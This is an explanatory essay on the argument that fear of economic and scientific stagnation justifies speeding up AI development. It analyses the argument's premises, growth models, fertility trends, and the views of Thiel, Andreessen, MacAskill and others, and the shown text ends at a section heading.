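# Stagnation risk as an argument for accelerating AI development

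## The argument in outline

The stagnation argument for accelerating AI rests on a prediction that, without advanced AI, economic growth and scientific progress will slow to a halt or reverse. If the prediction is right, people who would hold AI back for safety are also taking a risk. Accelerationists, who hold that AI development should go faster or that nobody should deliberately slow it, are the obvious people to make this argument, but others share the worry about stagnation. The investor Peter Thiel made that worry familiar in Silicon Valley. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the philosopher William MacAskill treats technological stagnation as a terrifying prospect in *What We Owe the Future*, which also puts runaway AI among the gravest extinction threats.

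MacAskill is a longtermist. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are, in the words of the EA Forum's *Essays on Longtermism Competition*, "a key moral priority of our time". Most of what longtermists write about AI concerns its dangers, but the same view can also support a case for building it.

*Stagnation* means a long period in which technology and living standards barely grow. *Decline* means that they fall. Slow growth is different from both, because at 1 percent a year incomes double in about 70 years and grow roughly twentyfold in three centuries. At 0.1 percent a year, one doubling takes about seven centuries.

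*Transformative AI* is AI that can do most of the work, including research, that now limits economic and scientific growth. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The economic part of the argument requires only transformative AI, but much of the fear and hope about AI is about superintelligence.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Stagnation would meet this definition if it lasted forever and most of the potential value lay in further progress, even if people lived in reasonable comfort. A stagnation that ends after two hundred years doesn't qualify, because the loss isn't permanent.

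How bad any of this would be depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, from an *impersonal view*, which also counts possible people whose existence depends on our choices. On a person-affecting view, a ten-year delay in curing cancer is a disaster for everyone who dies of it during the delay, while a failure to settle other solar systems in the year 5000 harms nobody. On an impersonal view, future generations could outnumber the living so heavily that whether they exist matters far more than when the cure arrives.

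With those terms in place, the argument has five premises:

1. Without transformative AI, growth will probably stop or reverse.
2. That would be a very great loss.
3. Transformative AI can prevent it.
4. Slowing AI development makes the loss larger or more likely.
5. The expected loss from slowing exceeds the AI risk that going faster would add.

The conclusion is that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it.

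Premises 1 to 3 are about whether AI is worth having. Someone can accept all of them and still want to wait thirty years, because only premise 4 concerns speed. The "or" in premise 4 covers two different harms. A delay might make the loss *larger* by a bounded amount, because people would go without benefits such as AI-designed medicines for another decade. Or it might make the loss *more likely* by raising the chance of permanent stagnation, in which the benefits never come and the loss is unbounded.

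Premise 5 compares the harm from delay with the extra risk that comes from hurrying. It is easy to misread as a comparison between the benefits of AI and its total risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent today and would still be 20 percent after five more years of safety research. Then hurrying adds no risk, and even a small harm from delay is enough to justify it. If the research would instead bring the chance down to 10 percent, hurrying adds ten percentage points of risk, and only a large harm from delay could justify it. So two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and still disagree about whether to slow down, because they disagree about how much more research would reduce it.

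### Three versions

People who make this argument often have different harms in mind, and an objection that is fatal to one form can leave another untouched.

Each year that advanced AI is delayed, people die of diseases it might help to cure and live in poverty it might end. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends acceleration on these grounds and deliberately leaves out the far future. Barnett argues that claims about the effects of AI policy over billions of years deserve very little weight, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years.

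This version does not need premise 1. Even if growth without AI continued at its usual rate, anyone who is ill now would be better off getting AI's benefits sooner. The loss in premise 2 is reduced to the benefits people miss while they wait, and premise 3 is reduced to the claim that AI would speed up medicine and growth. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 5. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one.

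Rough arithmetic shows why both of those answers come easily. About 170,000 people die each day, the figure Bostrom uses, or 62 million a year out of a population of 8 billion. If AI ended all those deaths as soon as it arrived (a very generous assumption), a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, in expectation, as a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies. The trade Barnett accepts reduces risk by more than twelve times that amount per year of delay, while the one Barnett refuses reduces it by about an eighth of that amount. Real proposals for delay could fall anywhere between those two cases, or outside them. Barnett expects them to resemble the second, thinking AI-caused extinction very unlikely and pointing out that aircraft, elevators and anaesthesia became safer through use at scale rather than through a halt in development.

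Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, in the book's online supplement, accepts that people would die because of a delay, but argues that superintelligence would kill those same people. This objection works if superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. For a reader who puts the risk at 10 percent, it cancels only a tenth of the benefit of avoiding delay.

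The supplement also argues that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI can all go ahead without superintelligence, a point that doesn't depend on near-certain doom. Barnett doubts that narrow tools would get far. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also required large-scale plants for liquefying helium. Barnett expects cures for cancer and ageing to depend on a similar build-out across the whole economy. How much of the medical benefit needs *general* AI is therefore an empirical question central to the disagreement.

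**Stagnation exposes humanity to extinction.** Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* makes this argument about economic growth in general. Humanity may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to care enough about safety. If growth stopped there, humanity would face the same danger every year until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe destroyed it. Faster growth might raise the danger at first, but people spend more on protecting their lives as they get richer, so growth would also end the dangerous period sooner.

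The argument gets its force from the way risk compounds. Suppose the *background risk*, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than the launch of advanced AI, stays at 0.1 percent. A stagnant civilization then has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding it for ten thousand. Over twenty years, though, the chance of catastrophe is only about 2 percent. Stagnation risk therefore gives rather little reason to refuse a short delay, unless background risk is much higher than in this example or is climbing fast.

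This version does require a strong form of premise 1, since the stagnation has to last. It needs only a weak form of premise 2, because you don't need a particular vision of a good future to think extinction is bad. Premise 3 has to be stronger, since AI must both restart growth and do so in a way that lowers background risk. The mechanism in Works in Progress, in which richer people pay for more safety, might not keep up if AI made new weapons cheap faster than it made people cautious. Premise 5 becomes a comparison between the background risk that accumulates while humanity waits and the *transition risk*, the one-off chance of catastrophe when advanced AI arrives.

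**Delay may mean that AI is never built.** A pause is a deliberate, supposedly temporary halt to developing more capable AI, and the fear is that it becomes a *permanent freeze*. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably cause an AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest. Wolajacy thinks a surge of investment is driving current progress, and that progress will be hard to restart once investors lose confidence.

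Some longtermists worry that advanced AI will not be developed, and they compare two futures to explain why that would matter. In one, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) destroys humanity this century. In the other, humanity is so afraid of this that it never builds advanced AI. People live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes them out. By then, humanity has realised perhaps a billionth of the possible value. Compared with a future that achieves half of the possible value, both futures lose practically the same amount, so this kind of stagnation would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died early.

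If those numbers are right, a permanent freeze would be worse than building AI with a 99 percent chance of extinction, because a 1 percent chance of achieving half of the future's potential value is worth millions of times more than a billionth of that value. This conclusion depends on valuing a thousand centuries of ordinary human life at close to zero, which an impersonal view permits when the alternative is a civilization spread across the stars. The comparison has little force on a person-affecting view, because almost everyone who would live in that civilization doesn't exist yet. Nearly any ethical view counts extinction as a disaster, but whether a long and pleasant plateau is also one depends on what you hope the future will hold.

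The case that AI is necessary for the better future is also weaker than it looks. Its proponents say that unaided science might need millennia to solve the hardest problems, that defence against engineered diseases and asteroids may take more foresight and coordination than humans can manage, and that running settlements across interstellar distances would almost certainly require autonomous machines. But a project that takes millennia could finish well within 100,000 years, so slowness alone can't establish that humanity never gets there. The argument also needs either some problems that human researchers could never solve, however long they worked, or an end to research, which is premise 1 again. The longtermists who make this case are fairly modest about policy. They don't call for maximum speed, but want people to count stagnation among the risks of a pause and to push beneficial AI forward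 while building safeguards.

The argument depends mostly on the "more likely" half of premise 4. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if humanity builds AI now, *r* the chance if it builds AI after a delay, and *q* the chance that the delay becomes a permanent freeze. If we ignore background risk and treat a frozen future as worth nothing, waiting is better when (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1 − *p*. If a delay would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a permanent freeze is below about 11 percent. If it would only cut the risk from 20 percent to 19, that chance has to be below about 1.2 percent.

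### The general reply

People who put AI risk first can grant that humanity needs AI and still reject the conclusion, because the argument shows at most that someone should build AI at *some* time. Many of them already believe that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI *until* people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. On an impersonal view, a ten-year delay gives up only one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of permanent disaster by more than that and really does end. To get from "eventually" to "soon", an accelerationist has to show that this view gives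 too little weight to people alive today, that background risk is high enough to make waiting dangerous, or that "later" is likely to turn into "never". Barnett also disputes the calculation itself, arguing that AI systems that destroyed humanity could go on to build a civilization and settle the cosmos in its place. That objection works only if such a civilization would be worth having, which many people doubt.

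### The dispute in late 2026

By December 2026 some of the people building the most advanced AI were asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably (Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has gone further and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it would delay the benefits of AI, and said so again on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On the same day wolajacy published the warning that a pause would probably end in an AI winter.

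## Why growth could stop without AI

Premise 1 is that growth will probably stop or reverse without transformative AI. The argument for it starts with the source of growth. A second tractor helps one more farm, but a better way of growing wheat can help every farm at once. Over the long run, income per person therefore depends mostly on how much people know, and it rises only as fast as they add to that knowledge.

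Economists often write the growth rate of knowledge, *g*, like this:

g = a·N^λ·A^(−β)

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of knowledge, and *a* is a constant for how well a society turns effort into discoveries. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make fewer than twice as many discoveries, because some of them find the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is zero, each 1 percent improvement takes as much work as the last, and if it is above zero, each takes more.

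In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) uses λ = 1 and β = 3 as one plausible pair of values. With these values, each doubling of knowledge cuts growth to an eighth (2³ = 8) unless the number of researchers rises eightfold. At 1 percent growth a year, knowledge doubles about every 70 years, so sustaining that rate would take 8 times as many researchers after 70 years, 64 times as many after 140 and 512 times as many after 210. In general, steady growth at rate *g* requires the research workforce to grow at βg/λ, which here is 3 percent a year.

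The table follows three possible workforces under these assumptions, each starting from growth of 1 percent.

| Number of researchers | Knowledge after 100 years | Growth rate then | Knowledge after 300 years | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 3% a year | 2.7 times today's | 1% | 20 times today's | 1% |
| Stays constant | 1.6 times | 0.25% | 2.2 times | 0.1% |
| Falls 1% a year | 1.4 times | 0.13% | 1.6 times | 0.01% |

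With a constant workforce, growth never reaches zero and knowledge has no upper limit, but after three centuries growth has fallen to 0.1 percent, slow enough to count as stagnation. Whether the workforce holds steady or shrinks makes little difference for the first hundred years, because most of the early slowdown comes from β.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence for a high β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of something that research improves, divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a team of fixed size would keep producing the same percentage gains. To count researchers across the whole economy, they divide research spending by graduates' wages, so that a pay rise isn't counted as extra research.

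The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) has been flat or falling. The same amount of research therefore produces at most about a twenty-third of the percentage growth it did in the 1930s.

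Moore's law is a mild case of diminishing returns to research, so it is a poor example to cite as proof that growth must stop. Forty years of doubling every two years is a millionfold improvement, so an 18-fold rise in researchers implies a β of only about 0.2. The β of 3 is for productivity in general, and it takes an enormous number of extra transistors to make an economy 1 percent more productive.

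*Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth commentary on an early version of the work, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, and an OECD chapter on the dispute treats the choice of metric as central. If a fixed number of plant breeders add the same number of bushels per acre every decade, their percentage gains shrink, but it seems odd to say that they are getting worse at their jobs.

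That is the case where λ and β both equal 1 in the equation. A constant workforce would then bring growth down from 1 percent to 0.5 percent after one century and 0.25 percent after three. But after three centuries people would know four times as much as today and would still be adding the same absolute amount every year, which few of them would call stagnation. The objection therefore matters only if β is near 1, because at a β of 3 the absolute gains shrink as well.

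Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, think that part of the measured decline is temporary. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they estimate that this lowered the average ability of researchers by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. Part of their evidence is that people who leave research for other work earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that those closest to leaving are less able than average. This drag should fade once the research share stops rising. Allowing for it, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high as the usual estimate, or about half a percentage point more a year in a standard model. In that model, though, long-run growth is proportional to growth in the labour force, so it would still stop if the labour force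 stopped growing.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents don't account for fell. If patents are a fair count of ideas, research is going reasonably well and something else is holding growth back. In that case, more research might not help much, whether people or AI did it, which would be a problem for both premise 3 and the usual defence of premise 1. But a patent can cover a breakthrough or a trivial change, and Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* puts breakthrough patents well below their peak.

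Official statistics may also miss a lot of what research now produces. Many very able people work on software, and free services such as web search barely show up in GDP. But this error can explain a decline only if it has grown over time, and MacAskill replies in *What We Owe the Future* that GDP probably missed even more before 1970.

*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short blog post, argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them. Over the very long run growth has accelerated, so the second effect has generally been stronger, and the slowdown of the past fifty years is the exception. This is a good reason to doubt that β alone will stop growth, but a weaker reason to expect the acceleration to resume, because the number of people who could look for ideas was rising for most of that history. Accordingly, Karnofsky, in *Why it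 matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, advises readers who want more innovation to think about population rather than about recapturing the culture of a golden age.

### A shrinking population

Growth models have usually assumed a population that is constant or rising. Jones asks what happens if it falls forever at a steady rate η (eta). Researchers then thin out at the same rate, and adding up all the discoveries they will ever make gives a finite total. Knowledge approaches a ceiling:

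ceiling ÷ today's knowledge = (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

where g₀ is the growth rate today. Take β = 3, λ = 1, and 1 percent for both g₀ and η. The bracket comes to 1 + 3 = 4, and the cube root of 4 is about 1.6. Knowledge, and with it income per person, ends up only about 60 percent above today's level, however long people go on working.

A workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year will do only as much work over all future time as today's workforce would do in a century at constant size. The ceiling in this example is therefore 1.6, the level a constant workforce reaches after 100 years in the table.

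How much do the exact numbers matter? With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, the other pair that Jones considers, the ceiling is about 1.9 times today's level. If Ekerdt and Wu's correction applied in full, it would bring β down from 3 to about 1.6 and raise the ceiling from 1.6 times to 1.8. Even with β = 0, so that ideas never get harder to find at all, incomes level off at about 2.7 times today's. So for a population that keeps shrinking, the dispute over Bloom and colleagues' measurements affects how high the plateau is, but can't remove it. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years as the time it takes knowledge to get halfway to the ceiling, which fits a population decline of half a percent a year. At 1 percent, the formula gives roughly 50 to 75.)

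Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards level off "for a population that gradually vanishes". Total output falls with the population, but income per person does not. For living standards to fall, people would have to lose knowledge they already have. That has happened on a small scale. The technology of Tasmania's isolated population got worse over thousands of years, and the few inhabitants of nearby Flinders Island died out. The economist Michael Kremer, whose discussion of these cases Jones cites, thought such losses were unlikely to matter much for the world as a whole. The reversal mentioned in premise 1 would therefore need some further cause, such as war or political collapse.

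Global fertility has fallen close to the level below which a population eventually shrinks. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and now has about 2.2, according to James's *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children* (2026). A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself where few children die, and slightly more where many do. The UN's 2024 fertility report counted 131 of 237 countries and areas below 2.1. These places hold about 68 percent of the world's people, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026).

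The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world population will rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (Dawn, *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says*, 2024). It also projects that the populations of 126 countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States, will keep growing until at least 2054.

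Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think world fertility has probably already dropped below replacement, in 2026, while the UN expects that around 2050. Their model projects that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Fertility is still trending down in 219 countries and areas, and they see no clear sign of lasting stabilization in any of them. The recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, which were expected to keep the world total up. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Mexico City now has a lower fertility rate than Tokyo.

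The two forecasts put the population peak about thirty years apart, but neither implies that a decline of 1 percent a year is imminent. The UN projects a total fall of about 1 percent between the peak and 2100. If generations are thirty years apart, a lasting decline of 1 percent a year corresponds to about 1.55 children per woman. In the 2019 UN figures that Jones uses, Germany was at 1.6, Japan at 1.4, and Italy and Spain at 1.3. The worked example therefore assumes that fertility worldwide falls to about Germany's level and stays there for centuries. The fall looks quite plausible now, but whether it would last that long is a guess about people many generations from now.

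### What could keep growth going

The equation depends on the number of researchers, and most people who could be good at research never get the chance to do it. Jones makes this point himself. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* includes a passage about how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors.

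At λ = 1 and β = 3, growth of 1 percent a year needs 3 percent more researchers every year, so a fourfold increase in researchers would sustain it for roughly 46 years and a tenfold increase for roughly 77. These increases could begin well before the world population peaks, but they can't continue indefinitely because the share of people doing research can't go above 100 percent. The United States has already used much of its own reserve. By Jones's accounting, about 1.7 percentage points of its 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary changes, such as longer schooling and a larger share of workers in research.

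Better institutions would have a similar effect. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* argues for reforming how research is organised, which would raise *a* in the equation. Doubling *a* would sustain 1 percent growth for another 23 years. Combined with a fourfold increase in researchers, it would sustain that growth until about 2095. After that, institutions would have to double their effectiveness every 23 years, and nobody has proposed a reform that would achieve this.

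A recovery in fertility is the only one of these remedies that could work indefinitely, and it might come from groups that already have large families. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. A group of one million people growing at 2 percent a year would outnumber eight billion others shrinking at 1 percent after about 300 years, provided its children kept to its way of life. MacAskill doubts that they would, since modern secular culture has already pulled some high-fertility religious groups towards the norm. Among countries as a whole there are "no hints yet" of how far birth rates will fall or when they might recover, write Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?*

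Governments might also pay for more children, but Jones warns that they could act too late. In a version of his model where families choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best possible policy early enough can return to lasting growth. If its population shrinks for too long first, it can get stuck on the path to the Empty Planet even if it then adopts that policy.

Some ways of getting more researchers don't rely on birth rates. Human cloning and genetic enhancement might supply more people with exceptional ability, and a country facing stagnation might drop its taboos against these technologies. AI that could do research would amount to a huge increase in the number of researchers, which is why people who worry about stagnation are interested in it.

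Even if the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would slow gradually. If the number leveled off today, growth in 2100 would still be about 0.3 percent a year under the harsher assumption of β = 3. Poorer countries could keep growing for decades after that by adopting knowledge that richer ones already have. A ten-year delay to AI is short compared with such a gradual slowdown.

### How likely is it?

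*What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) argues, much as Bloom and colleagues do, that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or fallen a little. Albert Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider took thousands of people and about $5 billion. An endnote gives a 35 percent chance that the world stagnates this century, making stagnation the most likely of MacAskill's four trajectories. Faster-than-exponential growth, perhaps because of AI, came second at 30 percent.

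That 35 percent is the chance of a slowdown in GDP growth not caused by a global catastrophe. Growth can slow without falling close to zero, so the chance that it stops this century should be lower.

Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety thought MacAskill's 35 percent estimate for stagnation was far too high. Their combined estimate was 5 percent, with individual answers between 1 and 10. Much of the gap comes from different views on whether transformative AI will arrive. MacAskill thought it only about 33 percent likely by 2100. If the world can't both get transformative AI and stagnate, his 35 percent falls entirely within the 67 percent of futures without it, which makes stagnation about 52 percent likely in those futures. One of the five forecasters put transformative AI at 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent of futures without it and a 25 percent chance of stagnation in those.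 The sevenfold gap in the overall estimates therefore shrinks to about twofold for stagnation without transformative AI (premise 1).

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill reports having "really changed my view on AI timelines" and takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. That should make stagnation less likely, but it doesn't affect premise 1, which is about whether stagnation would happen *without* AI. The available estimates of that risk range from one in four to about even, and they include slower growth as well as growth that stops. "Probably" is therefore too strong for the claim that growth would stop this century without AI. It is easier to defend over several centuries, if fertility stays low and nothing replaces the missing researchers.

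MacAskill suggests that the expected length of stagnation is probably more than a thousand years. He reasons that even someone who is 90 percent sure it would last only a couple of centuries, and gives just a 10 percent chance to ten thousand years, gets an average of about 1,180 years, 1,000 of which come from the 10 percent chance. The forecaster who gave transformative AI 80 percent puts less than 2 percent on a stagnation that long and expects about 600 years on average. Both averages depend heavily on small chances of very long stagnations, and those chances depend on how hard it would be for a stagnant civilization to start growing again.

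## How the argument took hold in Silicon Valley

Jones and MacAskill are mostly concerned with the coming centuries. The version of the argument that spread in Silicon Valley starts from the claim that technological progress slowed sharply around 1970, and that few people noticed because computers kept getting better. If that is right, stagnation has already begun once, in rich countries at peace, so people can take the risk seriously without relying on a forecast of birth rates.

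Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made this case in *The End of the Future*, an essay for National Review in October 2011. His plainest example was travel, which had become faster for centuries with ships, then railways, then cars and aircraft, until airlines retired Concorde in 2003. Thiel blamed a wider failure to find better sources of energy, and thought that breakthroughs in medicine had slowed too, according to The Week. Few people can judge progress in fields that take half a lifetime to learn, so he also used wages as an indirect measure. American real wages had been broadly stagnant since 1973, and Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes him as saying that anyone who believes such data "must reject the optimism of the scientific establishment".

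Thiel had no programme for ending the slowdown. The Manhattan Project had shown what a government could do for science, but he thought that a letter from Einstein would now get lost in the White House mail room. In his view, computers had become by default "the single great hope for the technological future". At the time he was also giving money to the Singularity Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky, which worked on the dangers of AI.

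The economist Tyler Cowen offered a different explanation in *The Great Stagnation*, published the same year. He argued that America had grown quickly thanks to low-hanging fruit, such as free land, schooling for bright children who had previously gone without, and a set of inventions that were easy to build on, and that most of it was gone by the 1970s. His remedy was to raise the social status of scientists, and he expected growth to recover eventually. Bloom and colleagues' later findings fit Cowen's explanation. But in a Hoover Institution interview with Peter Robinson (2024), Thiel said he suspected that the explanation might be a "self-serving excuse" for baby boomers who achieved less than their parents.

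Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, turned the complaint into a slogan: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." The firm's manifesto recommended investing in biotechnology, energy and the internet. The New Yorker article *Flight of Fancy* calls this underwhelming as investment advice but says people received the manifesto as a spiritual treatise. The belief in a long slowdown also became the starting point for "progress studies", a movement of writers and researchers who look for ways to speed up science. They and Thiel's followers draw different conclusions from this belief, according to The Scholar's Stage's *Has Technological Progress Stalled?* (2022).

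### From a slowdown to a case for speed

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) turned the debate about stagnation into an argument about how fast to build AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created the Mosaic web browser, had debated the slowdown with Thiel years earlier. The manifesto focuses less on whether progress slowed after 1970 than on what would happen if it stopped.

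Andreessen writes that growth has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Developed countries are losing people and resources have sharp limits, he argues, so only technology can sustain growth. He says a society that stops growing turns to zero-sum thinking and internal fighting, and eventually collapses. His argument resembles Jones's reasoning about a shrinking population, except that Andreessen leaves out the difficulty of finding new ideas. He expects advances in technology to lead to further advances at an accelerating pace.

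In his view, a "demoralization campaign" has held technology back for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "trust and safety". He also blames bureaucracy, monopolies, central planning and the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. His remedy is free markets and accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

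The manifesto covers the first four premises of the stagnation argument in some form, but not the fifth, because Andreessen never compares the harm of delay with the added risk of haste. He relies instead on the belief that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. His examples are hunger, darkness, cold and pandemics. In each case people survived long enough to invent a solution, which would be impossible after an extinction.

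404 Media and Fortune (2023) both accused Andreessen of attacking straw men. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what he thought about the lives that AI might end. The first objection is weaker now that Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban, which would slow medicine too if Barnett is right about the limits of narrow tools. But when Andreessen speaks of murder, he still counts only the deaths that slowing AI would cause, not those that AI itself might cause. Some of his defenders reply that a manifesto is meant to declare beliefs, not argue for them, which is fair, but the argument then has to be made elsewhere.

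Andreessen's list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two social media accounts from *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc. This online movement began in 2022, and its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many of the people who work on AI risk. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who ran the first account, argued from physics that living things and civilizations spread by capturing and using energy. On this view, growth follows a tendency of the universe, which a civilization resists if it lets regulators hold it back. E/acc therefore favors building quickly and letting competition decide what succeeds.

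Even if the physics is right, growth isn't necessarily good for anybody. The systems that capture the most energy might not be human, and early e/acc writers said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. Andreessen, by contrast, insists that the machines work for people. The encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* notes that many regard his essay as a manifesto for effective accelerationism, but readers can accept either the essay or the movement's views without accepting both.

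### Thiel's fear of a world authority

Meanwhile, Thiel had developed his complaint into a political theory. In the Hoover interview he mentions overregulation and poor schooling as causes of the slowdown, but he gives most weight to fear. Nuclear weapons, he argues, made science look like a trap humanity was setting for itself, and going slowly seemed better than racing towards Armageddon.

But the bombs fell in 1945, about 25 years before the slowdown he describes. Thiel explained the gap in a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, by saying that cultural change starts in childhood and that children raised on Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin took time to grow up. His account of nuclear power's decline is more concrete. He traces it to India, which got the bomb in 1974 after Canada and the United States had transferred reactor technology to it, rather than to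 the usual explanation of accidents beginning with Three Mile Island in 1979. He thinks American regulators then blocked new reactors to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, while officially citing safety. In both cases his evidence is mostly the order of events, and a slowdown in the early 1970s would also fit the oil shocks or Cowen's argument that the low-hanging fruit had run out.

Thiel then argues that stagnation and fear reinforce each other. When the economy stops growing, people can get ahead only by taking from one another, so politics turns nasty and people more readily accept authoritarian rule. Meanwhile, those who fear a catastrophe from climate change, engineered viruses or AI want rules that bind every country, which only something like a world state could enforce. That state would hold technology back to keep everyone safe, and no rival would remain outside to overthrow or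 outcompete it. "Once you get a totalitarian one-world government, you can't reverse it," he told Robinson. He ranks this danger alongside nuclear war.

In Thiel's theory, Armageddon is destruction by runaway technology, and the Antichrist is the world ruler or system that promises "peace and safety" from it. Thiel says he wants a narrow path between the two. He uses the Greek word *katechon*, from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, for the people and institutions that hold back chaos for a time.

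Apart from the theology, Thiel's fear is that a world state would freeze progress permanently. People can end fifty years of slow progress by changing their minds, but they would no longer be free to do so under such a state.

In June 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the world had already submitted to something of the kind. The American agencies that license drugs and nuclear reactors in effect regulate the whole planet, because other countries defer to them. He said nobody could design a small reactor and build it in Argentina, because people wouldn't trust the Argentinian regulators. Caution can evidently spread across borders without a world government. But other governments follow these agencies by choice and could stop, so the agencies' influence is weak evidence that a tyranny is coming.

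Thiel also concedes that faster progress might have been disastrous. He told Robinson that a world with the technology of *The Jetsons* might have destroyed itself by now, and that repeated confrontations like Kennedy's with Khrushchev in 1962 might not all have ended well. If so, the slowdown may have saved civilization, and ending it would bring the danger back. In the same conversation, he said effective altruists were winning Silicon Valley's debate about AI because the technology had many dangerous corner cases, such as drones that attack without a human in control. He still argues that a society with no growth is more dangerous, but this requires comparing the probabilities of risks that he says are hard to measure.

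### Thiel's doubts about AI

Thiel treats AI regulation as a step towards the end of the world, yet he expects surprisingly little from AI. He told Douthat that without it "there's just nothing going on", but he put its importance at roughly that of the internet in the late 1990s and wasn't sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but his doubt rests less on what the systems can do than on what blocks progress. He said that the world already has plenty of clever people and that things have been stuck for other reasons. If the problem is conformity, a conventionally clever machine may not help.

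The more convincing you find Thiel's explanation of stagnation, the less reason you have to accept premise 3, that AI can prevent it. Thiel blames fear and regulation, which would also obstruct discoveries made by AI. AI could help more if Cowen is right that easy discoveries have run out, because the shortage would then be of research effort, which AI could supply in enormous quantities.

It also makes Thiel's position hard to combine with that of accelerationists who expect superintelligence. If AI is about as important as the internet, delaying it does little harm, an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and a global authority to control AI would be a wild overreaction. If AI can transform everything, a delay does far more harm, but the fear of losing control of AI is also much more reasonable. Thiel could still reject a world authority in that case, but he could no longer treat the danger it is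 meant to prevent as minor.

### The quarrel with the pope

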